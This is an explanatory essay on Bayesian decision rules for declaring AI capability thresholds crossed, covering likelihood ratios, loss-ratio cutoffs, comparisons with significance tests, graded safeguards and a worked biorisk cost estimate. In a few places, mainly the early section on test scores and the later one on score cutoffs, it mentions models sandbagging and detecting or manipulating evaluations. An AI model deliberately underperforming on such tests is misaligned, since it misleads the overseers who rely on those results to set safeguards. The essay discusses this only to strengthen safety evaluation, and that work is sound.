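# Bayesian decision rules for declaring an AI capability threshold crossed

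## What it means to declare a capability threshold crossed

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for finding, measuring and limiting the most severe risks from its own models, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Anthropic published an early one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies with one. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation.

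Every framework contains thresholds, points set in advance at which the developer must examine a model more closely or protect it better. A developer could base them on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. It could also base them on risk, meaning the probability and size of the harm, as aviation regulators do when they cap the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. But those regulators have decades of accident data, and AI developers have no such record. Most developers base their thresholds on capability, meaning what the model is able to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry association, describes this as a compromise, because capability is closer to harm than computation is and easier to measure than risk.

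A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous capability at which a developer has promised stronger safeguards. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Its safeguards include classifiers (separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), controls on who may be exempted from them, and security against theft of the model's weights, the trained parameters that anyone with a copy could run. A determination is the formal decision to treat a threshold as crossed or not crossed.

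A determination concerns the model's true capability, which is what it could do for a capable and determined user. No one can observe this directly, so developers rely on test scores, which can be too low or too high. A score is too low if testers prompt the model badly, if users later build better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), or if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic warns in its policy that models may get better at detecting and manipulating tests. A score is too high when the test is easier than the real task. For example, a model can do well on a virology exam and still be unable to guide a novice through a failed experiment.

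### Two ways to be wrong

A child falls off her bike and her wrist swells. Her parents can't X-ray it, so they have to judge whether it's broken from the swelling and how much she says it hurts. If they treat a break as a sprain, the bone may set badly. If they treat a sprain as a break, the family loses an evening in a hospital waiting room. They could make either mistake even after weighing the evidence sensibly.

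A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can make two kinds of mistake. In a missed crossing, the developer treats the threshold as not crossed when the model's true capability is above it, and so releases a dangerous model with ordinary protections. In a false alarm, the developer treats the threshold as crossed when true capability is below it, and so pays for unnecessary safeguards and subjects users to needless refusals and delays. Given the same evidence, a more cautious developer misses fewer crossings but raises more false alarms. Better evidence can reduce both. Developers can also use interim safeguards, which apply while the determination is still open.

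### From a test result to a probability

Bayesian reasoning starts with what the developer believed before the test. That belief is the prior: strictly, a probability distribution over every level of true capability, though for a first calculation it can shrink to a single number, the probability that the model is above the threshold. Say it is 20%, perhaps because the previous model fell short and the new one is moderately stronger. Say also that a test flags 90% of models that have crossed and 20% of models that have not. (These figures are invented and describe no real test.) Among 1,000 models of this kind, the test would sort them like this:

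| | Flagged | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not crossed | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

Of the 340 flagged models, 180 (53%) have crossed the threshold. Of the 660 models that were not flagged, 20 (3%) have crossed it. These percentages are posterior probabilities, the probabilities the developer should assign to a crossing once the result is in. The 53% is well below the figure near 90% that many people expect from a test that catches 90% of dangerous models, because models below the threshold are four times as common here and the test also flags a fifth of them.

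The same sum has a shorter form. The likelihood ratio is how probable a result is if the model has crossed, divided by how probable it is if the model has not. For a flag that is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. For a clear result it is 0.1/0.8, or one eighth. Multiply the prior odds by it and the posterior odds come out:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A 20% prior is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. A flag raises the odds to 1.125, a probability of 53%, and a clear result lowers them to about 0.031, a probability of 3%.

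The developer should choose the action with the lower expected loss, which is the average loss from that action weighted by the posterior probability of each state of the world. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed crossing has a loss of 10. After a flag, the expected loss is 0.53 × 10, or 5.3, for not declaring and 0.47 × 1, or 0.47, for declaring, so the developer should declare even though the posterior probability of a crossing is only slightly above half. After a clear result, the expected losses are 0.3 for not declaring and 0.97 for declaring, so the developer should hold off. But if a missed crossing has a loss of 100, not declaring has an expected loss of 3 even after a clear result, and the developer should declare the threshold crossed although the model passed its safety test. Only the losses differ between these last two cases, and the next section uses them to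 derive a general cutoff.

### How developers word a determination

Developers' frameworks take their language from the practice of building tests for one of two purposes, not from a table like that one. A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a threshold. Testers can make it fairly easy, because a model that fails the simple version of a task is unlikely to manage the dangerous one. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model is above the threshold, so it has to resemble the real harm much more closely, for instance by giving novices a model's help with actual laboratory work. The invented test above is better at ruling out, because a clear result divides the odds by eight, while a flag multiplies them by only four and a half.

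The 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model in two cases. If the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, the company could deploy it under the ordinary package of required safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). If the capabilities had surpassed a threshold, the company could deploy the model after putting the stricter ASL-3 safeguards in place and checking in a follow-up assessment that it did not need even stricter ones. A model just below a threshold fits neither case well, and neither does a model whose position relative to the threshold nobody can establish.

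In the post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that fixed capability levels had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed them. In biology, for example, its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported a long wet-lab trial, which involves physical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish.

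The quick tests no longer provide much evidence about whether a model is dangerous. If nearly every recent model passes, dangerous or not, the likelihood ratio for a pass is close to one, and the posterior stays close to the prior.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, without claiming that the model had crossed the threshold. Developers in this position usually say they "cannot rule out" a crossing. The policy seems sensible when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. But the phrase tells readers almost nothing about the evidence, because no realistic test brings the probability of a crossing to zero. Even the clear result in the table leaves a 3% probability. In practice, "cannot rule out" has to mean that the probability is above some cutoff that the developer has, or should have, in mind.

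Anthropic acknowledges that precaution had a drawback. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act, but "we are not sure" was a weak argument for action.

### Two policies that moved off the line

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, and a later text of the policy both keep a list of capability thresholds, but crossing one no longer moves a model to a higher AI Safety Level. Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. Beside each threshold, it now lists what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it does not promise to do alone. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should make a "strong argument" that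 the harm in question will not become significantly more likely. Anthropic is to publish a Risk Report with its overall assessment every three to six months.

The change suits the evidence better than a yes-or-no line did, since an argument can be stronger or weaker, but now it is unclear how strong the argument must be. Anthropic concedes that parties may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. The threshold for sabotage by AI systems also depends on an unstated probability. It applies once it is "plausible" that a system could carry out sabotage that irreversibly affects the odds of a later catastrophe, and a reader could take "plausible" to mean 1% or 30%.

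Two people can agree on exactly what a model can do and still disagree on whether it has crossed a threshold defined by words like "significantly help". More testing would not settle that disagreement. A probability of crossing makes sense only if the threshold is defined precisely enough that a model is either above or below it. Developers can remove some of the vagueness by rewording their thresholds. In April 2026, after readers queried the wording, Anthropic issued version 3.1 with a clearer definition of its threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research.

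In December 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its model weights for anyone to download, introduced a policy that instead sorts each model into one of three tiers by comparing it with existing models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). DeepSeek does this separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. A model weaker than the strongest open-weight reference model is L1, and DeepSeek may release it. A model that matches or beats that reference but falls short of the frontier is L2 and needs further analysis, mitigations and the approval of an internal ethics committee. A model at or beyond the frontier is L3, and DeepSeek may not publish its weights unless it has documented a sufficient margin of safety between the remaining risk and its red lines.

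So at L3, DeepSeek withholds the weights unless there is a good enough case for releasing them. This default suits open-weight releases. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, explains that the safeguards on DeepSeek's own servers do not carry over to downloaded weights, so the company must test every open-weight candidate without them.

Comparing a model with existing ones is easier than judging its absolute danger, but the reference points rise as rivals release stronger models. A model that would have been L3 in one year can be L2 in the next with its capabilities unchanged. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry. The red lines are supposed to guard against that, but how well they do so depends heavily on the margin.

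A safety margin can be converted into a probability that a model has crossed the threshold only if the measurement's uncertainty is stated. Suppose DeepSeek's estimate of a model's risk had a normally distributed error and the prior were flat. An estimate one standard error below the red line would then leave about a 16% chance that the model was over it, and an estimate two standard errors below would leave about 2%. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), the most detailed press account, lists how to quantify the margin among the open questions. It also reports that DeepSeek is to record the severity and likelihood of each harm, along with the uncertainty and its sources, which would provide most of what a Bayesian determination needs. The policy commits DeepSeek to publishing a summary of test results and the reasons for a release, but not the estimates themselves.

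### The two missing numbers

To check any of these determinations, an auditor would need to know how probable a crossing must be before the developer applies safeguards, and how probable the developer thought it was. Without both numbers, the auditor may be unable to tell very different decisions apart. A developer that acts at 1% would apply safeguards after the 3% result above, while one that acts at 50% would wait for the flag, which puts the probability at 53%. When they acted, both could truthfully announce that they could not rule out a crossing and were taking a precautionary approach.

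No developer appears to have published either number for a capability threshold, though the evidence is indirect. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. The researchers found thresholds that relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. However, a risk tolerance is not quite the same as a cutoff for declaring a crossing, and a developer could have published a number in a report on a single model rather than in its framework. In February 2025, the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, listed how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold among the field's open questions.

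Developers have a respectable reason not to publish these numbers. The Forum argues against risk thresholds on the grounds that nobody has the historical data to estimate such probabilities reliably and that AI may fail in new ways. A published 12% might look like a measurement when it was a guess. But a developer that switches safeguards on, or leaves them off, has acted as though the probability fell on one side of some cutoff, whether or not anyone wrote the cutoff down. Stelling and colleagues argue similarly that a company that never states a risk tolerance still sets one through the mitigations it chooses, and outsiders then have little to examine. They add that when a company does state its tolerance, outsiders can see if the company later relaxes it. An outsider who sees safeguards go on can infer only that the cutoff was below the developer's probability of a crossing, which is also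 unpublished.

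## Turning error costs into a probability cutoff

In the last section, a 3% chance of a crossing was enough to justify declaring when a missed crossing cost 100, but not when it cost 10. Somewhere between those two losses the decision flips. Finding the point takes a table of what each action costs in each state of the world:

| | Model has crossed | Model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Declare | $a$ (correct) | $b$ (false alarm) |
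| Don't declare | $c$ (missed crossing) | $d$ (correct) |

Let $p$ be the posterior probability that the model has crossed. Declaring has an expected loss of $pa + (1-p)b$, and not declaring has an expected loss of $pc + (1-p)d$. The developer should declare when the first is smaller, which rearranges to

$$p\,(c-a) > (1-p)\,(b-d)$$

The bracket on the left is the extra cost of a missed crossing compared with declaring correctly. The bracket on the right is the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly holding off. The loss ratio $L$ is the first divided by the second, so the condition becomes $pL > 1-p$, or

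$$p > \frac{1}{1+L}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, $L$ is 1 and the developer should declare the threshold crossed when the probability of a crossing is above 50%. At $L = 10$ the cutoff is 9.1%, and at $L = 100$ it is 0.99%.

An auditor can also use the rule to infer what a developer's decision implies about $L$. At a posterior probability $p$, the two actions are equally good when $L$ equals $(1-p)/p$. In the last section, 20 of the 660 models with a clear result had crossed the threshold, so the break-even loss ratio is 640/20, or 32. A developer that does not declare a crossing after that result is acting as though a missed crossing is less than 32 times as bad as a false alarm.

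The subtractions matter because correct decisions can have costs too. Suppose safeguards cost 1 whether or not the model needs them, and releasing a model that has crossed the threshold does 11 of harm if there are no safeguards. If the safeguards stop all of the harm, $L$ is (11 − 1)/1, or 10. If they stop only half of it, declaring correctly still costs 6.5, $L$ falls to 4.5, and the cutoff rises from 9.1% to 18%. A developer with worse safeguards should therefore be slower to use them, because they give less protection at the same cost. The table lacks a stronger action. If the developer could withhold the model at a cost of 3 in either state, that would be better than using the half-effective safeguards once the probability of a crossing exceeded 36%.

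Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues for this reason that we must specify a precaution before we can say when it is justified. His example is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons to protect the ozone layer. Some of the replacement chemicals proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration in poorer countries. The phase-out causes these harms whether or not the original fear was right, so they raise both $a$ and $b$, and both increases raise the cutoff.

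### Where the rule comes from

The idea of weighing errors by their seriousness is old. Edgeworth credited it to Gauss and Laplace in 1887, in a passage reprinted in the textbook chapter *Decision functions*. Abraham Wald developed it into a general theory, beginning with a paper in 1939. According to *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011), Wald gave each possible error a weight and insisted that choosing the weights was not a question for mathematics or statistics. Wald was not a Bayesian, but he used prior probabilities to prove theorems. When he had no prior, he recommended the minimax rule, which picks the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss.

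Leonard Savage supplied the other half in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), in which a rational person holds personal probabilities, updates them by Bayes's rule and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Giocoli describes the book as a failure on its own terms, since Savage had hoped to rebuild conventional statistics on this theory and found that he couldn't, although economists did adopt it.

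Manufacturers face a similar problem when they approve a production process. They approve it if its capability index, a measure of how comfortably the output stays within specification, reaches a set value such as 1.33. (High capability is good here, so approving a process corresponds to clearing a model.) The index is only estimated, often from 20 to 50 parts, so a process whose true index equals the set value will pass about half the time. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same cutoff as above, approving a process only if the probability that it is below standard is at most 1/(1+L). With a normal approximation and no prior information, the estimate must exceed the set value by a margin that is zero at $L = 1$, 1.28 standard errors at $L = 9$, 1.645 at $L = 19$ and 2.33 at $L = 99$. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework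 for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), by the same researchers, compares this margin with guard-banding, the practice in measurement standards of tightening an acceptance limit to allow for measurement error.

In Jiang and Yang's simulation with 32 parts and a loss ratio of 20, the margin cut the expected loss from 8.05 to 0.53. This overstates the margin's benefit, because the simulated process is exactly on the line between acceptable and unacceptable, and the loss figures are consistent only with counting every approval of it as a mistake. The plain rule approves it about 40% of the time, so its expected loss is about 0.4 × 20 = 8. If the process were slightly better, approving it would be correct. The plain rule's expected loss would then be about 0.6, while that of the stricter rule, which rejects the process 97% of the time, would be about 0.97. A margin lowers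 the average loss over all the processes a factory might see, but can raise the loss for some of them.

The same arithmetic applies to the safety margins in the last section. With a flat prior, a margin of one standard error is enough only if $L$ is below 5.3, and a margin of two standard errors is enough only if $L$ is below about 43.

### How much evidence the rule demands

A probability above 1/(1+L) is the same thing as odds above 1/L. Since posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the developer should declare when

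$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1}{L \times \text{prior odds}}$$

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) derives this threshold for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful outputs. If an unsafe release is 100 times as costly as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the threshold is 0.01. Testers can then clear the model only if their result is at least 100 times as probable from a safe model as from an unsafe one. The number of prompts without a harmful output needed to reach that ratio depends on how rare the harm is. Kaur divides one error cost by the other, which gives the same $L$ as the table above only if correct decisions cost nothing.

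A developer can use the odds form to identify, before running a test, when its result cannot change the decision. The invented test in the last section had a likelihood ratio of 1/8 for a clear result and 4.5 for a flag, and the prior odds were 0.25. At $L = 10$ the threshold for the likelihood ratio is 0.4, so the developer should declare only if the test returns a flag. At $L = 100$ the threshold is 0.04, which is below both ratios, so the developer should declare whatever the result.

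Most evaluations produce a score rather than a flag, so someone has to choose the score at which to declare. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, which treats scores from the two kinds of model as two overlapping bell curves. Measure the score in standard deviations above the average for models that have not crossed, and let the average for crossed models be $\delta$ higher. If both curves have the same spread, the likelihood ratio at a score $x$ is $e^{\delta x - \delta^2/2}$. Setting this equal to the threshold above and taking logarithms gives the score cutoff:

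$$x^* = \frac{\delta}{2} + \frac{1}{\delta}\left(\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi} - \ln L\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the prior probability of a crossing. If $\pi$ is 1/2 and the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is halfway between the two averages. The cutoff rises if crossings are less likely and falls if missing one is worse. It depends on the logarithm of $L$, so multiplying $L$ by ten always moves it by the same distance, which is 1.15 standard deviations when $\delta$ is 2.

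The formula works only if higher scores are always stronger evidence of a crossing. That can fail if the curves have different spreads, or if a capable model deliberately underperforms. A dangerous model might then be more likely than a harmless one to produce an implausibly low score. The probability cutoff would still be right, but no single score cutoff would match it.

### A comparison with a 5% significance test

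A scientist testing whether a model has crossed the capability threshold would usually assume that it hasn't, and would reject that assumption only if a model below the threshold had less than a 5% chance of scoring at least that high. This caps the rate of false alarms at 5% but sets no limit on the rate of missed crossings.

Take a test on which the two averages are two standard deviations apart, a prior of 10% and a loss ratio of 50. (These numbers are illustrative.) The Bayesian cutoff is

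$$x^* = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 9 - \ln 50) = 0.14$$

Models that have not crossed score above 0.14 about 44% of the time, and models that have crossed score below it about 3% of the time. Counting one false alarm as a loss of 1, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.443 for false alarms plus 0.1 × 0.032 × 50 for missed crossings, or 0.56. The table compares this with the other policies a developer might follow:

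| Policy | Score cutoff | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian rule | 0.14 | 44% | 3% | 0.56 |
| Minimax rule | −0.26 | 60% | 1% | 0.60 |
| Always declare | none | 100% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 5% significance test | 1.64 | 5% | 36% | 1.85 |
| Never declare | none | 0% | 100% | 5.00 |

The significance test has more than three times the loss of the Bayesian rule and twice the loss of declaring the threshold crossed every time without testing. Its loss is so high because it misses more than a third of the dangerous models, and each miss adds a loss of 50. The minimax rule does nearly as well as the Bayesian rule without using a prior, though it makes the same decisions as the Bayesian rule would with a prior of 20%.

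Among 1,000 such models, a developer following the Bayesian rule would declare the threshold crossed for about 496, but only 97 of those would have crossed it. Four out of five declarations would be false alarms. If so many false alarms would make governments and other developers stop listening, that harm belongs in the false-alarm cell of the loss table, where it would lower $L$ and raise the cutoff.

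Choosing a fixed error rate still implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. The likelihood ratio at the 5% test's cutoff is 3.63. With a 10% prior, that cutoff is right only if $L$ is 9/3.63, or about 2.5, so a developer using the test is acting as though a missed crossing were two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. With even prior odds, the implied $L$ falls to 0.28, which would make the false alarm the worse mistake. A developer that believed $L$ was 50 could justify the 5% test only with a prior of about 0.5%.

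The implied loss ratio also depends on which claim has to meet the 95% standard. Jiang and Yang show that approving a process only when its lower 95% confidence bound exceeds the required level is equivalent to using a loss ratio of 19. This corresponds to an AI developer clearing a model only when it is 95% sure the model is below the threshold. With the same flat prior, a developer that declares a crossing only when it is 95% sure the model is above the threshold has a loss ratio of 1/19. Both developers could say they use a 95% standard, but their implied loss ratios differ by a factor of 361.

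The 5% level has a fairly accidental history. Kaivanto traces it to Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1925 that it was "convenient to take this point as a limit". To save space, Fisher printed only selected values in his statistical tables, with 5% prominent among them, and other researchers worked from the tables. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed the modern theory of testing, wrote in 1933 that the investigator must balance the two kinds of error. Their theory allows a developer to choose a 44% false-alarm rate if the error costs justify it, so the fault lies with the habit of using 5% everywhere.

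With a conventional cutoff, everyone knows the number in advance, a developer can't adjust it after seeing an inconvenient result, and nobody has to defend a prior. A developer can also get the first two advantages by publishing its loss ratio and prior before testing. The third is harder to match, because outsiders will find the prior the easiest part to dispute.

### When the size of the crossing matters

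The two-by-two table assigns the same loss to every missed crossing, whether the model is barely over the threshold or far beyond it. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, gives the example of a buyer inspecting a batch of manufactured goods. The buyer would switch from accepting the batch to rejecting it at some share of defective items, but the strength of that preference depends on the actual share. Accepting a batch full of defects is a much worse mistake than accepting one just over the switching point.

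To allow for this, let $\theta$ be the model's true capability and $t$ the threshold. Let $M(\theta)$ be the extra cost of missing a crossing at that level, and $F(\theta)$ the extra cost of a false alarm. The developer should declare when

$$\int_{\theta>t} M(\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta \;>\; \int_{\theta<t} F(\theta)\,\pi(\theta\mid x)\,d\theta$$

where $\pi(\theta\mid x)$ is the posterior distribution after test result $x$. The left side is the average cost of a missed crossing, counting each possible level of capability by its probability, and the right side does the same for false alarms. If $M$ and $F$ are constants, the rule shrinks back to the simple cutoff.

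When error costs aren't constant, the probability of a crossing may not be enough to decide. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, and a missed crossing costs 5 for every unit by which the model exceeds the threshold. Model A has a 10% chance of being one unit over. Not declaring has an expected loss of 0.1 × 5, or 0.5, against 0.9 for declaring, so the developer should not declare. Model B also has a 10% chance of having crossed, but if it has, it is ten units over. Not declaring now has an expected loss of 5, still against 0.9 for declaring, so the developer should declare. A developer that reported only "10%" for each model would leave out how far each might exceed the threshold, which is why the two decisions differ.

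Losses that grow with distance from the threshold can justify a higher cutoff, and so less caution, than fixed losses. Suppose the posterior is normal and both losses are proportional to the distance from the threshold, with the loss from a missed crossing growing ten times as fast as the loss from a false declaration. The two expected losses are then equal when the posterior mean is 0.90 standard deviations below the threshold, which leaves an 18% chance of a crossing. With fixed losses and $L = 10$, the cutoff was 9.1%. It is higher here because any crossing is probably narrow, and missing a narrow crossing now causes little loss.

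Jiang and Yang considered continuous losses for manufacturing but chose fixed ones because engineers find them easier to interpret and apply. The case for fixed losses is weaker in AI. Helping a few more people make a known toxin and helping someone design a new pathogen could both count as crossings, but the harms differ greatly in size.

### More than two actions

A developer can usually choose safeguards somewhere between full and none. *Decision Theory and Bayesian Methods*, a set of lecture notes from a statistics course at Simon Fraser University, describes a commuter who can cycle, drive, take public transport or stay at home. The loss from cycling is 0 in sunshine and 8 in rain. For public transport the losses are 2 and 5, for driving they are 5 and 3, and for staying at home the loss is 25 in either weather. The commuter should cycle if the chance of rain is below 40%, take public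 transport if it is between 40% and 60%, drive if it is higher, and never stay at home.

The same method works for a capability threshold. The losses below are again invented:

| Action | Model has not crossed | Model has crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary protections | 0 | 100 |
| Interim safeguards | 1 | 21 |
| Full safeguards | 5 | 5 |

With only the first and last rows, $L$ is 95/5, or 19, and the developer should switch to full safeguards at a 5% probability. Adding the middle row replaces that cutoff with two. Interim safeguards become the best choice at 1.25%, and full safeguards at 20%. At a 3% probability, a developer without the interim option would keep ordinary protections, with an expected loss of 3. Interim safeguards would reduce that loss to 1.6.

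An intermediate action isn't always worth having. If the loss after a crossing with interim safeguards were 90 instead of 21, their expected loss at the old 5% cutoff would be 5.45, compared with 5 for each of the other two actions. The developer would then have no reason to use interim safeguards at any probability of a crossing.

Kaivanto also has a middle category, though it isn't an action of this kind. He gives regulators deciding whether to allow an innovation a red light, a green light and an amber "wait-and-monitor" zone. The light is red when the costs are so lopsided that the regulator should intervene after practically any test result, green when it should allow the innovation after practically any result, and amber in between. In his illustrations, the light is red only when the best cutoff puts both the detection and false-alarm rates within about 0.4 percentage points of 100%.

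By that standard the amber zone is very wide. For the test in the worked case, with a 10% prior, his formulas put the start of the red zone at a loss ratio of about 13,000 and the start of the green zone at about 1/165, though he doesn't work out this case himself. A weaker test narrows the zone. If the averages were only one standard deviation apart, red would begin at about 210, and if the test were worthless, it would begin at 9. Poor evidence is therefore not a reason to wait, because the decision then depends on the prior and the losses.

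A developer with a loss ratio of 50 would be deep in the amber zone, but under the rule it should still declare if the score is above 0.14. Amber means that the decision depends on the test result. It does not justify delaying safeguards until a better test is available, because a developer that waits under ordinary protections risks the same harm as one that decides not to declare. Kaivanto's answer is the regulatory sandbox, a trial limited in time and scale so that a mistake can do less damage while regulators learn. He doubts that sandboxes suit general-purpose AI models, because nobody can list all their uses and so nobody can estimate the costs of a wrong decision. This objection is weaker for a capability threshold, which covers one kind of harm, but the cost of a false alarm still depends on everything that users would have done with the model.

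Developers already take graded precautions, often without stating what triggers them. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, Anthropic concluded that the model had met the company's threshold for existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) but not the one for novel weapons (CB-2). Anthropic introduced protective measures for both categories.

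A proposal from the same year would keep those two thresholds as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would track a bottleneck in making a weapon, using something developers can measure, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how much human correction the model needs. The reasoning is that, because nobody can ethically test whether a model could take someone all the way to a working weapon, evaluators need evidence about nearly the whole process to conclude that a model has crossed a threshold, but can conclude that it hasn't by pointing to one missing or uncertain step. Developers would commit to the warning levels beforehand and justify any decision not to escalate.

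The complaint is fair, but it is about a way evaluators reason that the Bayesian rule already forbids. A missing step lowers the probability of a crossing by as much as its likelihood ratio warrants, and then someone has to check whether the remaining probability is below the cutoff. If it is 2% and the loss ratio is 100, the developer should still declare the threshold crossed. Warning levels are most useful to a developer that won't calculate a posterior, since they give it something definite to act on. The interim safeguards in the table depend on the probability that a model has crossed a single threshold, whereas each warning level is a new threshold with its own probability and loss ratio.

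The proposal leaves experts to define the levels. They would need to know how well each measurement separates dangerous models from harmless ones, how common dangerous models are, and how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. Picking a round number instead, such as a halving of the time a novice needs, would be about as arbitrary as Fisher's 5% significance cutoff.

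## Setting the loss ratio and answering for it

Every loss ratio so far has been an invented number. To get a real one, a developer has to estimate what its safeguards cost, $S$, and how much harm they prevent once a model has crossed the threshold, $H$. If the safeguards cost the same in either state, a false alarm wastes $S$, while a missed crossing lets through $H$ but saves $S$. The loss ratio is then

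$$L = \frac{H-S}{S}$$

and the cutoff of 1/(1+L) becomes simply $S/H$. The developer should declare a crossing when its probability exceeds the cost of the safeguards divided by the harm they would prevent. If $S$ is larger than $H$, no probability is high enough, and the developer should look for cheaper or better safeguards, or consider withholding the model.

### What each mistake costs

The harm that safeguards prevent is a product of four things:

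$$H = r \times s \times D \times T$$

Here $r$ is the fall in the annual probability of a disaster when safeguards are in place everywhere, $s$ is the share of that fall due to this one developer, $D$ is the damage if the disaster happens, and $T$ is the time in years until someone corrects the mistake.

The share $s$ is easy to forget. A terrorist blocked by one developer's classifiers may turn to another developer's model, so $s$ is close to zero if equally capable models are available without protection, and much larger if no other model has the capability.

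The time $T$ depends mostly on who holds the weights. When a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can switch on the safeguards once misuse or a better test reveals the missed crossing. Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded or thieves have copied. The harm then continues until defences improve or the capability becomes so common that one more copy makes no difference. If that takes five years instead of six months, $H$ is ten times as large.

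An irreversible mistake also removes the option to decide again later. Kaivanto includes the value of that option in the loss from wrongly allowing something harmful. The idea comes from the economics of wilderness, where a society that preserves land can still build on it later but can't restore the wilderness after building. Similarly, a developer that keeps its model's weights private can reconsider releasing them when it has a better test. The option is worth nothing if nobody expects the tests to improve.

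A false alarm causes more ordinary losses. Classifiers use computing power on every request and sometimes block a virologist's legitimate question. The developer may have to delay the release to build them. Users lose whatever they would have done with the model in the meantime, which is the hardest loss to estimate because most of it never appears in the developer's accounts.

### An estimate for biological weapons

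The calculation is easiest to try in biology, because researchers have asked experts for some of the numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) can supply a figure for $r$. It summarises a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3% as a baseline, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments.

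In a separate scenario, AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards) and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The relevant difference is the 0.85 percentage points by which these safeguards lower the estimated risk. Subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% would mix two scenarios, and subtracting the 0.3% baseline from 1.25% would overstate the reduction by the 0.1 points of added risk that remain with the safeguards in place.

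Part of the 0.85-point fall is due to DNA screening, which developers don't control, and the rest depends on all developers acting. Suppose one developer's safeguards account for a fifth of the fall.

For $D$, Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses the death tolls of natural epidemics to estimate that an engineered one that takes off would kill about 2.5 million people, and values each death at $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. The estimate leaves out illness, lost schooling and economic damage.

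The other inputs are invented. Say that a missed crossing lasts six months, and that the safeguards cost $500 million over the model's time in service: $150 million for computing, $150 million for delay, and $200 million in benefits that users lose to mistaken refusals. The expected number of deaths prevented is

$$0.0085 \times 0.2 \times 2{,}500{,}000 \times 0.5 = 2{,}125$$

At $8.75 million each, they are worth $18.6 billion. The cutoff is 0.5/18.6, or 2.7%, and $L$ is about 36.

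The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values:

| Input | Middle value | Range | Cutoff across the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in annual risk, $r$ | 0.85 points | 0.014 to 2.8 points | none to 0.8% |
| Developer's share, $s$ | 20% | 5% to 50% | 11% to 1.1% |
| Deaths per epidemic, $D$ | 2.5 million | 0.4 to 4.5 million | 17% to 1.5% |
| Time to correction, $T$ | 6 months | 3 to 12 months | 5.4% to 1.3% |
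| Cost of safeguards, $S$ | $500 million | $5 billion to $50 million | 27% to 0.27% |

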